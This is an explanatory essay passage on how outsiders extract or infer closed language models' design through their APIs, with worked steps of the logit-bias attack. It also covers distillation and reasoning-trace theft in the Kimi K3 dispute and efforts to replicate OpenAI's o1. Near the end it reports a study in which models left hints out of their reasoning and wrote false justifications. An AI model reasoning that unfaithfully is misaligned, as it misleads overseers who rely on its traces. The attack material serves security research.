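The team knew of no commercial API that returned every logit, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature known as logit bias. An investigator could combine the two to work out how far each token's logit was from that of the most likely token. Suppose "the" is the most likely next word and the investigator gives "zebra" a bonus of 40. The API then returns log-probabilities of about 0 for "zebra" and −25 for "the". The difference is 25, and subtracting the bonus leaves −15, so the logit of "zebra" was originally 15 below that of "the". Each request could compare four tokens with "the".

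An investigator doesn't need all 50,000 tokens either, only slightly more than the width. For a width of 2,048, looking up 2,100 tokens under each of 2,100 prompts takes 2,100 × 2,100 ÷ 4, or about 1.1 million requests. OpenAI allowed the team to attack five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
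| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the last layer, *W*, almost exactly, apart from an unknown transformation. They proved that more queries could not remove this uncertainty. Transforming the hidden vectors and making the opposite change to *W* leaves every logit the same, because the two changes cancel out. Anderson's proof about mental images relied on the same cancellation. Infinitely many versions of the layer are therefore possible, all with the same width.

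Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They still concluded that the width was probably 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and because faulty outputs would push the measurement up. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters (weights) for each token, since most known models of that width have about 7 billion. Both inferences were reasonable, but they relied on what other designers had done and could be wrong if this model's designers had tried something new.

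OpenAI and Google soon changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers returned a log-probability only for the token the model had chosen and no longer offered logit bias. A provider could instead keep both features and make the model appear wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small by adding random numbers to its hidden vector and matching columns to its last layer. The model then appeared to be 1,024 wide, and its predictions barely changed.

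### Measuring through a narrower interface

Ellis and colleagues developed a method named NightVision for these restricted APIs, which don't let the investigator choose which tokens to look up. For each prompt, the investigator has the model generate one token many times, and learns the log-probability of whichever token comes up. The investigator can build the matrix only if the same few thousand tokens come up at least once under every prompt.

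This takes a huge number of requests. If all 50,000 tokens were equally likely and the investigator used 2,100 prompts, only about 270 tokens would have come up under every prompt after 300,000 draws from each, too few to measure a width of 2,048. After 350,000 draws, about 7,400 would have, which is more than enough. Real models give some tokens much higher probabilities than others, so NightVision searches for prompts that make the probabilities more even, such as five random characters from Arabic, Braille and emoji. It also discards prompts and tokens with too many missing observations. The tests used 20,000 prompts with up to a million draws each.

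NightVision estimates a model's depth, meaning its number of layers, from the time it takes to start replying to a long input. Transformers use a process called attention, which compares each token of the input with others. The work this involves grows with the square of the input's length, so for long inputs the time is roughly

time = α + β × depth × length² × width

NightVision finds α and β by timing open models whose depth and width are known. If a model's reply time rises twice as steeply with length² as that of a 32-layer model with the same width and hardware, the method infers 64 layers. It then calculates the total number of parameters. With the proportions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which it uses as a default, this is approximately

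parameters = 2 × vocabulary × width + 13 × depth × width²

Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, which gives 8.03 billion parameters, the correct figure.

The team tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10 per cent, but the worst were off by 49 to 64 per cent. Even when the team supplied the true width, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53 per cent on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. For a model with 32 layers, an error of that size means an estimate of about 15 or 49 layers.

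A typical measurement took about 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and the result would be less accurate than the one obtained for a few dollars on ada and babbage. NightVision needed between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as a version of the 2024 attack that also receives one log-probability at a time but can use logit bias. More efficient prompts might reduce the number of tokens needed, but for now the API restrictions have worked well, though they haven't blocked the measurement completely.

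Some of NightVision's failures had identifiable causes. Even the maximum budget was too small to measure the width of Llama 3.1 8B. Estimates of depth and parameter count for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters were often off by more than 100 per cent, because attention took up too little of their running time. Two of IBM's Granite models could not accept inputs long enough for the timing to work. Ellis and colleagues did not test NightVision on any commercial API. They ran every model themselves, one request at a time on a single graphics processor. Accuracy was similar on another type of processor, but a commercial service may spread a model over many processors and handle many customers' requests at once.

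### Measuring how much a model remembers

A customer who receives only text can still estimate how much a model has memorised, which depends partly on its size. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) used 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. He gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and asked for the next word. Larger models predicted more of the words correctly. He also used four obscure texts to measure how well each model guesses words it hasn't memorised.

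This produced 444 measurements for each model. Nikolić combined them into a single index *z*, weighted to separate the models as widely as possible, and fitted a curve to 19 open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

size in billions of parameters = 41.18 × *e*^(0.62*z*)

An index of 0 corresponds to 41 billion parameters, and an index of 1 to about 77 billion. To check the curve, he left out each model in turn, fitted the curve to the other 18 and used it to predict the size of the missing one. Every prediction was between half and twice the true size. Measuring a model took 123,000 short prompts, or a few million tokens, a tiny fraction of NightVision's token budget.

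But these 19 models were all dense, which means they use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters among specialised parts and use only a few of those parts for each token. For these, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on size. He makes two estimates, one by halving the size given by the curve and the other by comparing the model directly with dense models of known size, and reports the higher. When he tested this on 16 open mixtures of experts, the bound never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of that size, which is too wide a range to infer the actual number from the bound. The halving was necessary because the curve gave 302 billion parameters for one model that has 176 billion.

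Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models and again reported lower bounds, since he did not know which of them were mixtures of experts. The highest was 433 billion parameters, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a lower bound of 111 billion, which he took as a sign that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger and was improving them by other means. The bounds are too loose to support that, because models with 130 billion and a trillion parameters could both have a lower bound of 111 billion. One of the trillion-parameter open models he tested had that bound.

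The method also assumes that developers have not tried to defeat it. A model will look smaller than it is if its developer trains it not to reproduce famous books, perhaps because of copyright, or specialises it heavily in a subject such as programming. A model that reasons at length before answering could look larger, so Nikolić left out models whose reasoning he couldn't switch off.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how much factual knowledge it has memorized. The test consists of 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model cannot work out such a date and has to store it, and earlier research suggests that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models. A model's true size may be about three times higher or lower than the estimate.

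The two methods disagree about some closed models. For one of OpenAI's mini models, Nikolić reports that Li's method gave 137 billion parameters, while his own curve gave 21 billion, from which he derived a lower bound of 12 billion. The methods also disagree about whether Anthropic's small Haiku model became larger or smaller between versions 3.5 and 4.5. Nikolić attributed the disagreement to Li's penalty for wrong answers, which the revised version of Li's paper no longer uses. Until the true sizes are known, the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either method's figures.

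### Asking the model

A customer could also ask a model how its developers built it. The answer is unreliable because the model generates it by predicting likely tokens, a process that doesn't count the model's layers or measure its width. A model can give its specifications correctly if they were in its training data or in the instructions that its developer adds to each conversation. But people wrote most of the training data before the model existed, so the AI systems it describes are mostly older ones. The data may also include conversations with other companies' chatbots, so the model may give another system's name as its own.

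Models often generate false details when they lack the facts. Li asked GPT-4o about an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. Its answer correctly treated the contest as real but gave made-up names for the challenges. Li could check the names against a public archive, but outsiders have no such record of a closed model's design. A made-up figure for a model's width is also harder to spot than a made-up name, because any number that designers commonly choose looks plausible.

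Asking a model the same question about itself repeatedly adds little evidence, since the same weights can produce the same mistake every time. Asking a related model doesn't provide independent evidence either. Li found that models with shared weights tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, often enough that these mistakes can help show that two models have a common origin. A developer can also train a model to refuse the question or give a prepared answer. A model's claims about itself are therefore best treated as guesses to test. An investigator can compare a claimed width with a measured one, but has no similar way to check the model's claims about its training.

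### Dimensions of a design the investigator already assumes

These methods are strong evidence that outsiders can learn some of a model's specifications by using it. Each method assumes a type of design and estimates its dimensions. None has detected an unfamiliar architecture or identified how a developer trained a model.

The rank method requires the fewest assumptions because it depends only on the last step, in which the model turns a hidden vector into logits. Finlayson and colleagues note that the hidden vector could come from any neural network. A laboratory could therefore replace everything before the last step with a new design, and the investigator would still measure the width correctly without noticing the change.

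The memory tests also reveal little about architecture. Li chose obscure facts because better designs and training methods help models reason but do not seem to help them store more facts per parameter. The test is useful as a measure of size because its results are mostly unaffected by the improvements that a rival would want to know about.

NightVision assumes more, and its timings of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models show what happens when those assumptions are wrong. In some layers, these models replace attention with a method whose computation grows in proportion to the input's length, not its square, and their timings did not fit the line for the other models. Suppose only eight of a model's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The part of the time that grows with the square of the length will rise a quarter as steeply as expected, so an investigator who assumes an ordinary transformer will infer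 eight layers. Ellis and colleagues could explain the odd timings because Alibaba had published the design, but someone studying a closed model could attribute similar timings to faster hardware.

The formula for the parameter count has a similar weakness. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts with a width of 2,048 and 48 layers. With Llama's proportions, the formula gives it 3.2 billion parameters. This is close to the 3.4 billion that the model uses for each token, but the model has 30.5 billion in total. An investigator who measured width and depth perfectly but didn't know the model was a mixture of experts would underestimate its total size by a factor of nine.

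Some tests can show which of several known designs a model uses. Most language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the numbers in the vector, which removes one direction, but a constant that the model adds afterwards normally hides the loss. Carlini and colleagues cancelled the constant by subtracting the average logits over all the prompts. The rank then falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm but not if it uses RMSNorm. The test correctly identified LayerNorm in ada and babbage. However, a new rescaling method might give the same result as either of these two.

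Finlayson and colleagues come closest to detecting something about training. If a model's logits change but stay within the same limited set of possible combinations, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the set changes too, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. A customer can thus learn that the model changed and roughly how much, but not what data the developer used or what it rewarded the model for. This kind of research is usually called *model stealing*. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the separate components that earlier work had taken from language models: the last layer, some prompts, and the decoding algorithm, which picks a token based on the logits.

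Researchers have copied some small neural networks almost exactly by querying them. According to Carlini and colleagues, those methods do not work on commercial language models, which are far larger, accept only whole tokens as input and contain parts such as attention that the methods cannot handle. The team saw no obvious way to recover layers beyond the last one.

Measurements of size could still hint at a new idea if a model is much better than an older one of the same size. But they have to be good enough to rule out growth, and even then the cause might be better data or longer training. Nikolić found that his lower bounds on the size of Google's smaller Gemini models had risen about fourfold in one generation. He suggested that the models had either grown a great deal or changed fundamentally in architecture, but his data could not distinguish between the two.

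### What the weights add

Someone who has a model's weights can count its parameters directly. Developers who publish weights usually include a short configuration file that gives the model's width, depth, vocabulary size and number of experts. Ellis and colleagues read the true values for all their models from such files. With a copy of the weights, an investigator can also record every internal number, switch off individual parts and train the model further, without paying the provider or being limited in which scores they can see. An unusual layer would show up as weights that don't fit any familiar layer, but without the code, the investigator would still have to work out what calculation uses them.

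Many different training runs could lead to similar weights. If the junk-mail filter's table gives the word "lottery" a score of 3, its makers may have counted the word in a million messages or in ten million, or set the score by hand. A language model's weights also don't include the methods its developers tried and abandoned, which might be more useful to a rival than the weights themselves. The reasons that other choices worked are missing too. Anyone can examine the weights of GPT-2 Small and find that about a dozen of its 768 directions barely matter, but they can't tell from the weights alone why training had that result.

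The configuration file reveals even less about training. The 8-billion-parameter versions of IBM's Granite 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 all have 40 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same number of attention heads. Among the dimensions that Ellis and colleagues list, the only difference is that Granite 3.3 has four more tokens in its vocabulary. A rival who knew all those dimensions exactly would have learned almost nothing about how IBM improved the model between releases.

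## Does training on a model's answers reveal how it was made?

A rival who cannot work out how a developer improved its model may still be able to copy the improvement by distillation. In distillation, a model usually called the student learns from answers produced by another model, the teacher, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Developers often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released their weights. Adversarial distillation uses another company's model as the teacher without permission.

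### What the student trains on

To distil a language model through its interface, a developer sends it thousands of prompts and saves the replies. The student then reads each prompt and predicts the reply one token at a time. If it gives the teacher's actual next token a probability of *p*, its error at that point, called the loss, is

loss = −ln *p*

A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the loss. This procedure doesn't require knowing the teacher's architecture or how it was trained. The student can be any model that can learn to predict text.

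Logits carry more information than text. Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour has a pet", and the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 60 per cent, "cat" 30 per cent and "rabbit" 10 per cent. A reply contains only one of those words. With the logits, the developer can calculate all three probabilities and train the student to match them:

loss = −(0.6 × ln *p*(dog) + 0.3 × ln *p*(cat) + 0.1 × ln *p*(rabbit))

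From replies alone, the developer would have to send the same prompt about 2,100 times to estimate the figure for "cat" to within about one percentage point. Anyone copying a commercial model usually can't get the full list of scores, because providers return a few of them at most.

Reasoning traces can teach a student model the steps that lead to an answer. Suppose the question is what remainder 2¹⁰ leaves when divided by 7. A student trained on the answer alone learns to write "2" after this question. A trace might show that 2³ is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, so 2⁹ also leaves 1 and 2¹⁰ leaves 2. A student trained on the trace has to predict each of those steps, and the same method works for 2¹⁰⁰. Partly for this reason, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full traces and show users a summary or nothing at all.

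### Style without ability

In 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations. They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from one sharing website, and trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens.

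About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated roughly 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming, the students did no better than the same models before the imitation training, and sometimes did worse, even when they were given more imitation data.

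The crowd workers had been judging the answers' style. When Gudibande and colleagues asked a technical question about two learning algorithms, both ChatGPT and the student model gave an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the student's sounded just as authoritative but was wrong throughout.

Copying a single skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in the Wikipedia test and trained a student only on those. The student's accuracy on the test quickly approached ChatGPT's. The team concluded that broad imitation would need an enormous and far more varied set of examples. Starting from a better model was the quickest way to get a better student, because ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the students had, and the imitation data was perhaps a thousandth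 of what a model normally trains on.

So in 2023 distillation barely threatened a leader's position, except in narrow areas. That conclusion depended on the student models of the time, which were small, learned from finished answers that didn't include the reasoning, and got no further training.

### What the reasoning adds

All three conditions have changed. Copiers can start from much stronger models, and some have tried to get the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Tingwei Zhang and two co-authors in which even a rough reconstruction of the reasoning helped. Zhang's team put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and used its visible answers and summaries to write plausible reasoning traces. A student model with 7 billion parameters solved 76.0 per cent of 500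 maths problems when trained on these traces, compared with 68.4 per cent when trained on answers alone.

Copiers can also train the student further by reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts succeed. A student with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a certain kind of problem will almost never succeed in 64 attempts, so it has nothing to learn from. If distillation raises the chance to 1 in 50, at least one of 64 attempts will succeed 73 per cent of the time, and the student can then improve through practice. A small gain from distillation may therefore make a large difference after reinforcement learning, or it may make none because practice would have taught the same skill anyway.

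In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study that compared student models before and after training on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI began each training run from the same pretrained student. One version of the student learned from what an ordinary user sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

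OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact traces usually did better after the first round of training. After the additional training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing tested, and with less computing the other student did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the tests were cybersecurity benchmarks, that the additional training was reinforcement learning, and that the computing was what the student used while answering. One possible explanation is that a student trained on full traces writes long reasoning of its own, which helps only if it has enough computing to finish.

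OpenAI took the results as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit how much cyberattack ability a copier gains, but the results also show that the visible material was enough to produce the better student under some conditions. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting that data easily obtained from current interfaces improved students' reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. OpenAI studied one area of skill and has a commercial reason to want its traces protected, but both studies found that practice after distillation makes the exact traces less important.

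This affects how to read OpenAI's figures on its defences. Automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. These figures measure how well the defences keep the reasoning hidden. If a copier can train a model nearly as well on the summaries, hiding the reasoning hinders copying much less than the figures imply.

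### Comparing hidden traces with an open model

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Many people suspected that it had learned from American models. Panfilov and colleagues could look for signs of this because they had found a flaw that let them recover hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They could not compare the recovered text with the originals, but on 120 programming problems its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported. The team told the companies about the flaw before publishing, and afterwards could no longer exploit it.

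They then gave Kimi K3 the first 1 per cent of a trace from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, often just a few tokens, as the start of its own reasoning. Kimi wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer itself. For one geometry problem, the opening from Opus was four tokens, "This is a known". Kimi's answer began with the same heading as Opus's and placed the points on a number line in the same way. Without those tokens, Kimi set out the problem differently.

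To measure the effect, the team used 30 difficult questions, half of them in science and mathematics. They counted how many of the single tokens, pairs and triples in the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer also appeared in Kimi's. They generated up to 100 answers with and without the borrowed opening, and took the closest match each time. As a control, they did the same with Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, and with Kimi and Inkling each given openings from the other. The table gives the average overlap with the model that supplied the opening, first without the opening and then with it.

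| Model answering | Opening taken from | Science and maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

Kimi's answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, but only the two changes in the first row were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The control rows make it less likely that Kimi simply follows any model's style after seeing a few words of it. Without the opening, Inkling's answers resembled Opus's more than Kimi's did, so anyone comparing only the finished answers might have suspected the wrong model.

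In further tests, an opening from Opus also shifted the reasoning style of another open model, GLM-5.2, and an opening from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shifted Kimi's. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable change.

If Kimi was trained on Claude's traces and the answers that followed them, a Claude-like opening might well prompt a Claude-like answer. But Panfilov and colleagues stated that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They had few questions, could not be sure of the traces' exact wording, and did not control all of the models' settings. Kimi might also have picked up Claude's manner from text other people had posted online, even if Moonshot never prompted Claude.

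It is also unclear how reliably the test detects distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, to generate some of Inkling's early training data. If so, Inkling learned from a Kimi model, yet an opening from Kimi K3 barely changed its answers. The two Kimi models may differ in style, or Inkling's later training may have masked the effects of its early data. Either way, finding no shift is weak evidence that a developer did not distil.

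### The dispute over Kimi K3

American companies have made more direct accusations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI observed attempts to extract its models' reasoning starting on 1 July 2026, at first in small numbers. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. It later found similar activity across more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

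The campaign is weak evidence about how Moonshot made Kimi K3. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, Moonshot released the model on 16 July, so the requests of 24 and 25 July came too late to contribute to it. The earlier requests were few and began about two weeks before the release. OpenAI also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. The campaign could have helped a later model, and OpenAI's account shows what it thinks people close to Moonshot were willing to do.

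Anthropic's accusation involves larger numbers. In a September report, it said that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, those customers believed they were talking to Kimi, and Moonshot kept some of the conversations to train a reasoning model. If this is accurate, Moonshot had a reason to query Claude at scale, because it could sell the answers, and its customers supplied realistic prompts, so it did not have to invent them.

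In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was made by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The US government has taken up the complaint because it is concerned that distillation may help China and Russia get similar models for a fraction of the cost. China rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI.

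American companies disagree about distillation. The Indian Express reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended it as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. The newspaper also noted that OpenAI had earlier accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying one of its models, and that Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June.

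The public evidence therefore consists mainly of the companies' accounts of their records and the stylistic tests by Panfilov and colleagues. The companies identify people and requests, but only Anthropic says anything about what Moonshot did with the replies. The tests measure the finished model's style but don't show how it acquired that style. Together, this evidence makes it fairly likely that Moonshot used some output from American models in training, but it doesn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from that output.

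### How far copying can go

If each of the 300,000 requests that Anthropic described produced 5,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion. That is ten times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used, but less than a thousandth of the trillions of tokens on which developers train large models. At the same length, OpenAI's 16,000 requests would come to 80 million tokens, well within the range of the 2023 experiments. Amounts like these cannot supply most of what a leading model knows, so the copier first needs a capable model of its own. Making one takes data, hardware and a good deal of design knowledge.

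But a capable student may not need much text to learn a skill. Zhang's experiment used 10,000 questions, and Gudibande and colleagues brought a student close to ChatGPT on one kind of question with 6,000 examples. CNAS points out that a copier can choose prompts that target the skills its model lacks. OpenAI mentions that a model can also learn from another model's judgements about which answers are better and why, so a copier could have the teacher grade the student's own attempts. A grade is only a few tokens long, but unlike a ready-made answer, it gives feedback on work the student has just done.

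If providers make their models less informative to remove the risk, they also make them less useful to paying customers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats this trade-off as a contest between a teacher that has to remain useful and a student that adapts to whatever it can get. Even a perfect defence at the provider's own interface would not stop developers from getting a model's answers in other ways. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of legitimate customers' conversations with Western models, which leaves the provider with no suspicious account to block.

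Both arguments can be right. Distillation is a poor way to build a capable model from nothing, but it works well for giving an already capable model particular skills that its developer doesn't know how to produce. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power it has to train on them. The experiments of 2023 suggest that it also depends on how good the student model is to begin with.

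A leader could therefore keep its method secret and still lose much of its lead. Suppose rivals would need two years to discover the method themselves, but only four months to distil the resulting skill once the leader starts selling access. The leader's advantage in that skill would then last four months, or ten if it first used the model privately for six. Hanson expected the forgone revenue to make such a delay hard to sustain, but the faster rivals can distil, the more of its lead the leader loses by selling early.

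Like the learner who reproduced the odd-or-even program without its counter, the rival has copied a skill without the method behind it, so it has to start again when the leader applies its secret method to another subject. In the skill it has copied, though, the rival may overtake the leader if it continues with reinforcement learning on its own problems and is better at that than the leader.

### What a trace gives away about the design

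The student's developer could read the reasoning traces as well as train on them. Panfilov and colleagues note that these traces can reveal a model's methods and the training techniques its makers used, which is one reason competitors value them.

Opus's trace for the geometry problem is a good example. After the words that the team gave to Kimi, the trace continues, "AIME problem. Answer is 468. Let me verify." (The AIME is an American mathematics competition.) It then sets out the coordinates. The answer is correct and comes before any calculation, so the problem was very probably in the model's training data. A user would not guess this from the visible answer, which opens with an orderly derivation. A rival who read the trace would have learned something about the training data, and would also have seen the model check a remembered answer by working it out.

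It would be harder to learn why the model checks its work. Anthropic's engineers might have written examples of careful checking for it to imitate. They might have rewarded only correct final answers, and checking became more common because it made correct answers more likely. Or they might have used another model to grade each step. Any of these procedures could produce a model that writes "Let me verify", and a rival who wanted to train the habit without copying another model would need to know which one works.

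Some features of a trace favour one explanation over another. A GPT-5 trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered is full of fragments and repeated words, such as "We need need comply, internal reasoning maybe pick topic". People who write examples for a model to imitate would be unlikely to write like that. The fragments fit better with training that rewarded results and gave little weight to readability, or that penalised length. An engineer who already had those possibilities in mind could narrow them down, then test the remaining ones on a small model.

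Traces are also an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications that left out the hints. Other researchers have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so the low percentages may exaggerate the problem. Even so, an engineer who took such a trace literally would sometimes reconstruct a process that never took place.

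A rival that only wants a model that checks its work doesn't need to answer these questions, because a student model can learn that habit from the traces no matter which procedure produced it.

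## Did outsiders work out how OpenAI trained its first reasoning model?

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The company described o1's abilities at length but said little about how it had trained the model. Many researchers wanted to know how to train a model to check its own work, as o1 did. About four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 in mathematics, and published its own method. R1's release is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that outsiders cannot infer a new design. It isn't a clean test, because DeepSeek could have worked from OpenAI's hints, found the method independently or copied OpenAI's outputs.

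### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason productively in its chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace. It said the training taught o1 to notice and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first one failed.

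OpenAI published two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the amount the model used to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74.4 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. The early version that customers could use, o1-preview, solved 44.6 per cent, and the older GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent. OpenAI also published a few of o1-preview's reasoning traces in full.

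In the post, OpenAI did not explain what it rewarded the model for, which problems it trained the model on, or which algorithm it used to adjust the weights. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI said it decided to hide the full reasoning after weighing several factors, including the user experience, the ability to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, and "competitive advantage".

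Some of what OpenAI published may have misled readers. It reported that o1's score rose to 93 per cent when o1 generated 1,000 answers to each problem and a learned scoring function ranked them. A reader could easily have assumed that a similar scorer had guided the training. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview with three of the researchers, presented o1 as a combination of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, chose its moves partly by tree search, which explores many possible continuations. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a talk posted in October 2024, again covered reinforcement learning, sub-steps and error correction.

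### What outsiders inferred

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University started work on the day OpenAI announced o1 and published its first findings within a month, in *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The team began with eight of OpenAI's sample traces. The traces were longer for harder problems. Words such as "if" and "consider" often marked points where the model weighed several possibilities, and "wait" and "alternatively" marked where it reconsidered. Two doctoral students in mathematics also went through o1's reasoning on mathematical problems and mapped its structure.

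Qin and colleagues concluded that a model should learn from the whole search for a solution, including the wrong turns, instead of from a direct route to the answer. Their first idea for producing such text was tree search. The tree starts from the problem to be solved, and each branch is a possible next step. A second model, called a process reward model, grades every step. When a step gets a low grade, the program returns to an earlier point and tries another branch. Writing out the search in order, including the abandoned branches, produces text that resembles an o1 trace.

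Qin and colleagues also considered letting the model decide when to backtrack, having one model criticise another's reasoning, and asking people to write down everything they thought while solving a problem. With just 327 training examples, a model that learned from complete searches scored about 8 percentage points higher on a set of 500 mathematics problems than one that learned from direct solutions. They called this approach "the most crucial component of O1 technology that we have successfully decoded".

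That claim was too strong, because the experiment showed that examples of backtracking can help a model, but not that OpenAI had used any. Elsewhere in the same report, Qin and colleagues were more careful, calling their explanation of why long reasoning works a hypothesis and saying they lacked sufficient evidence for it.

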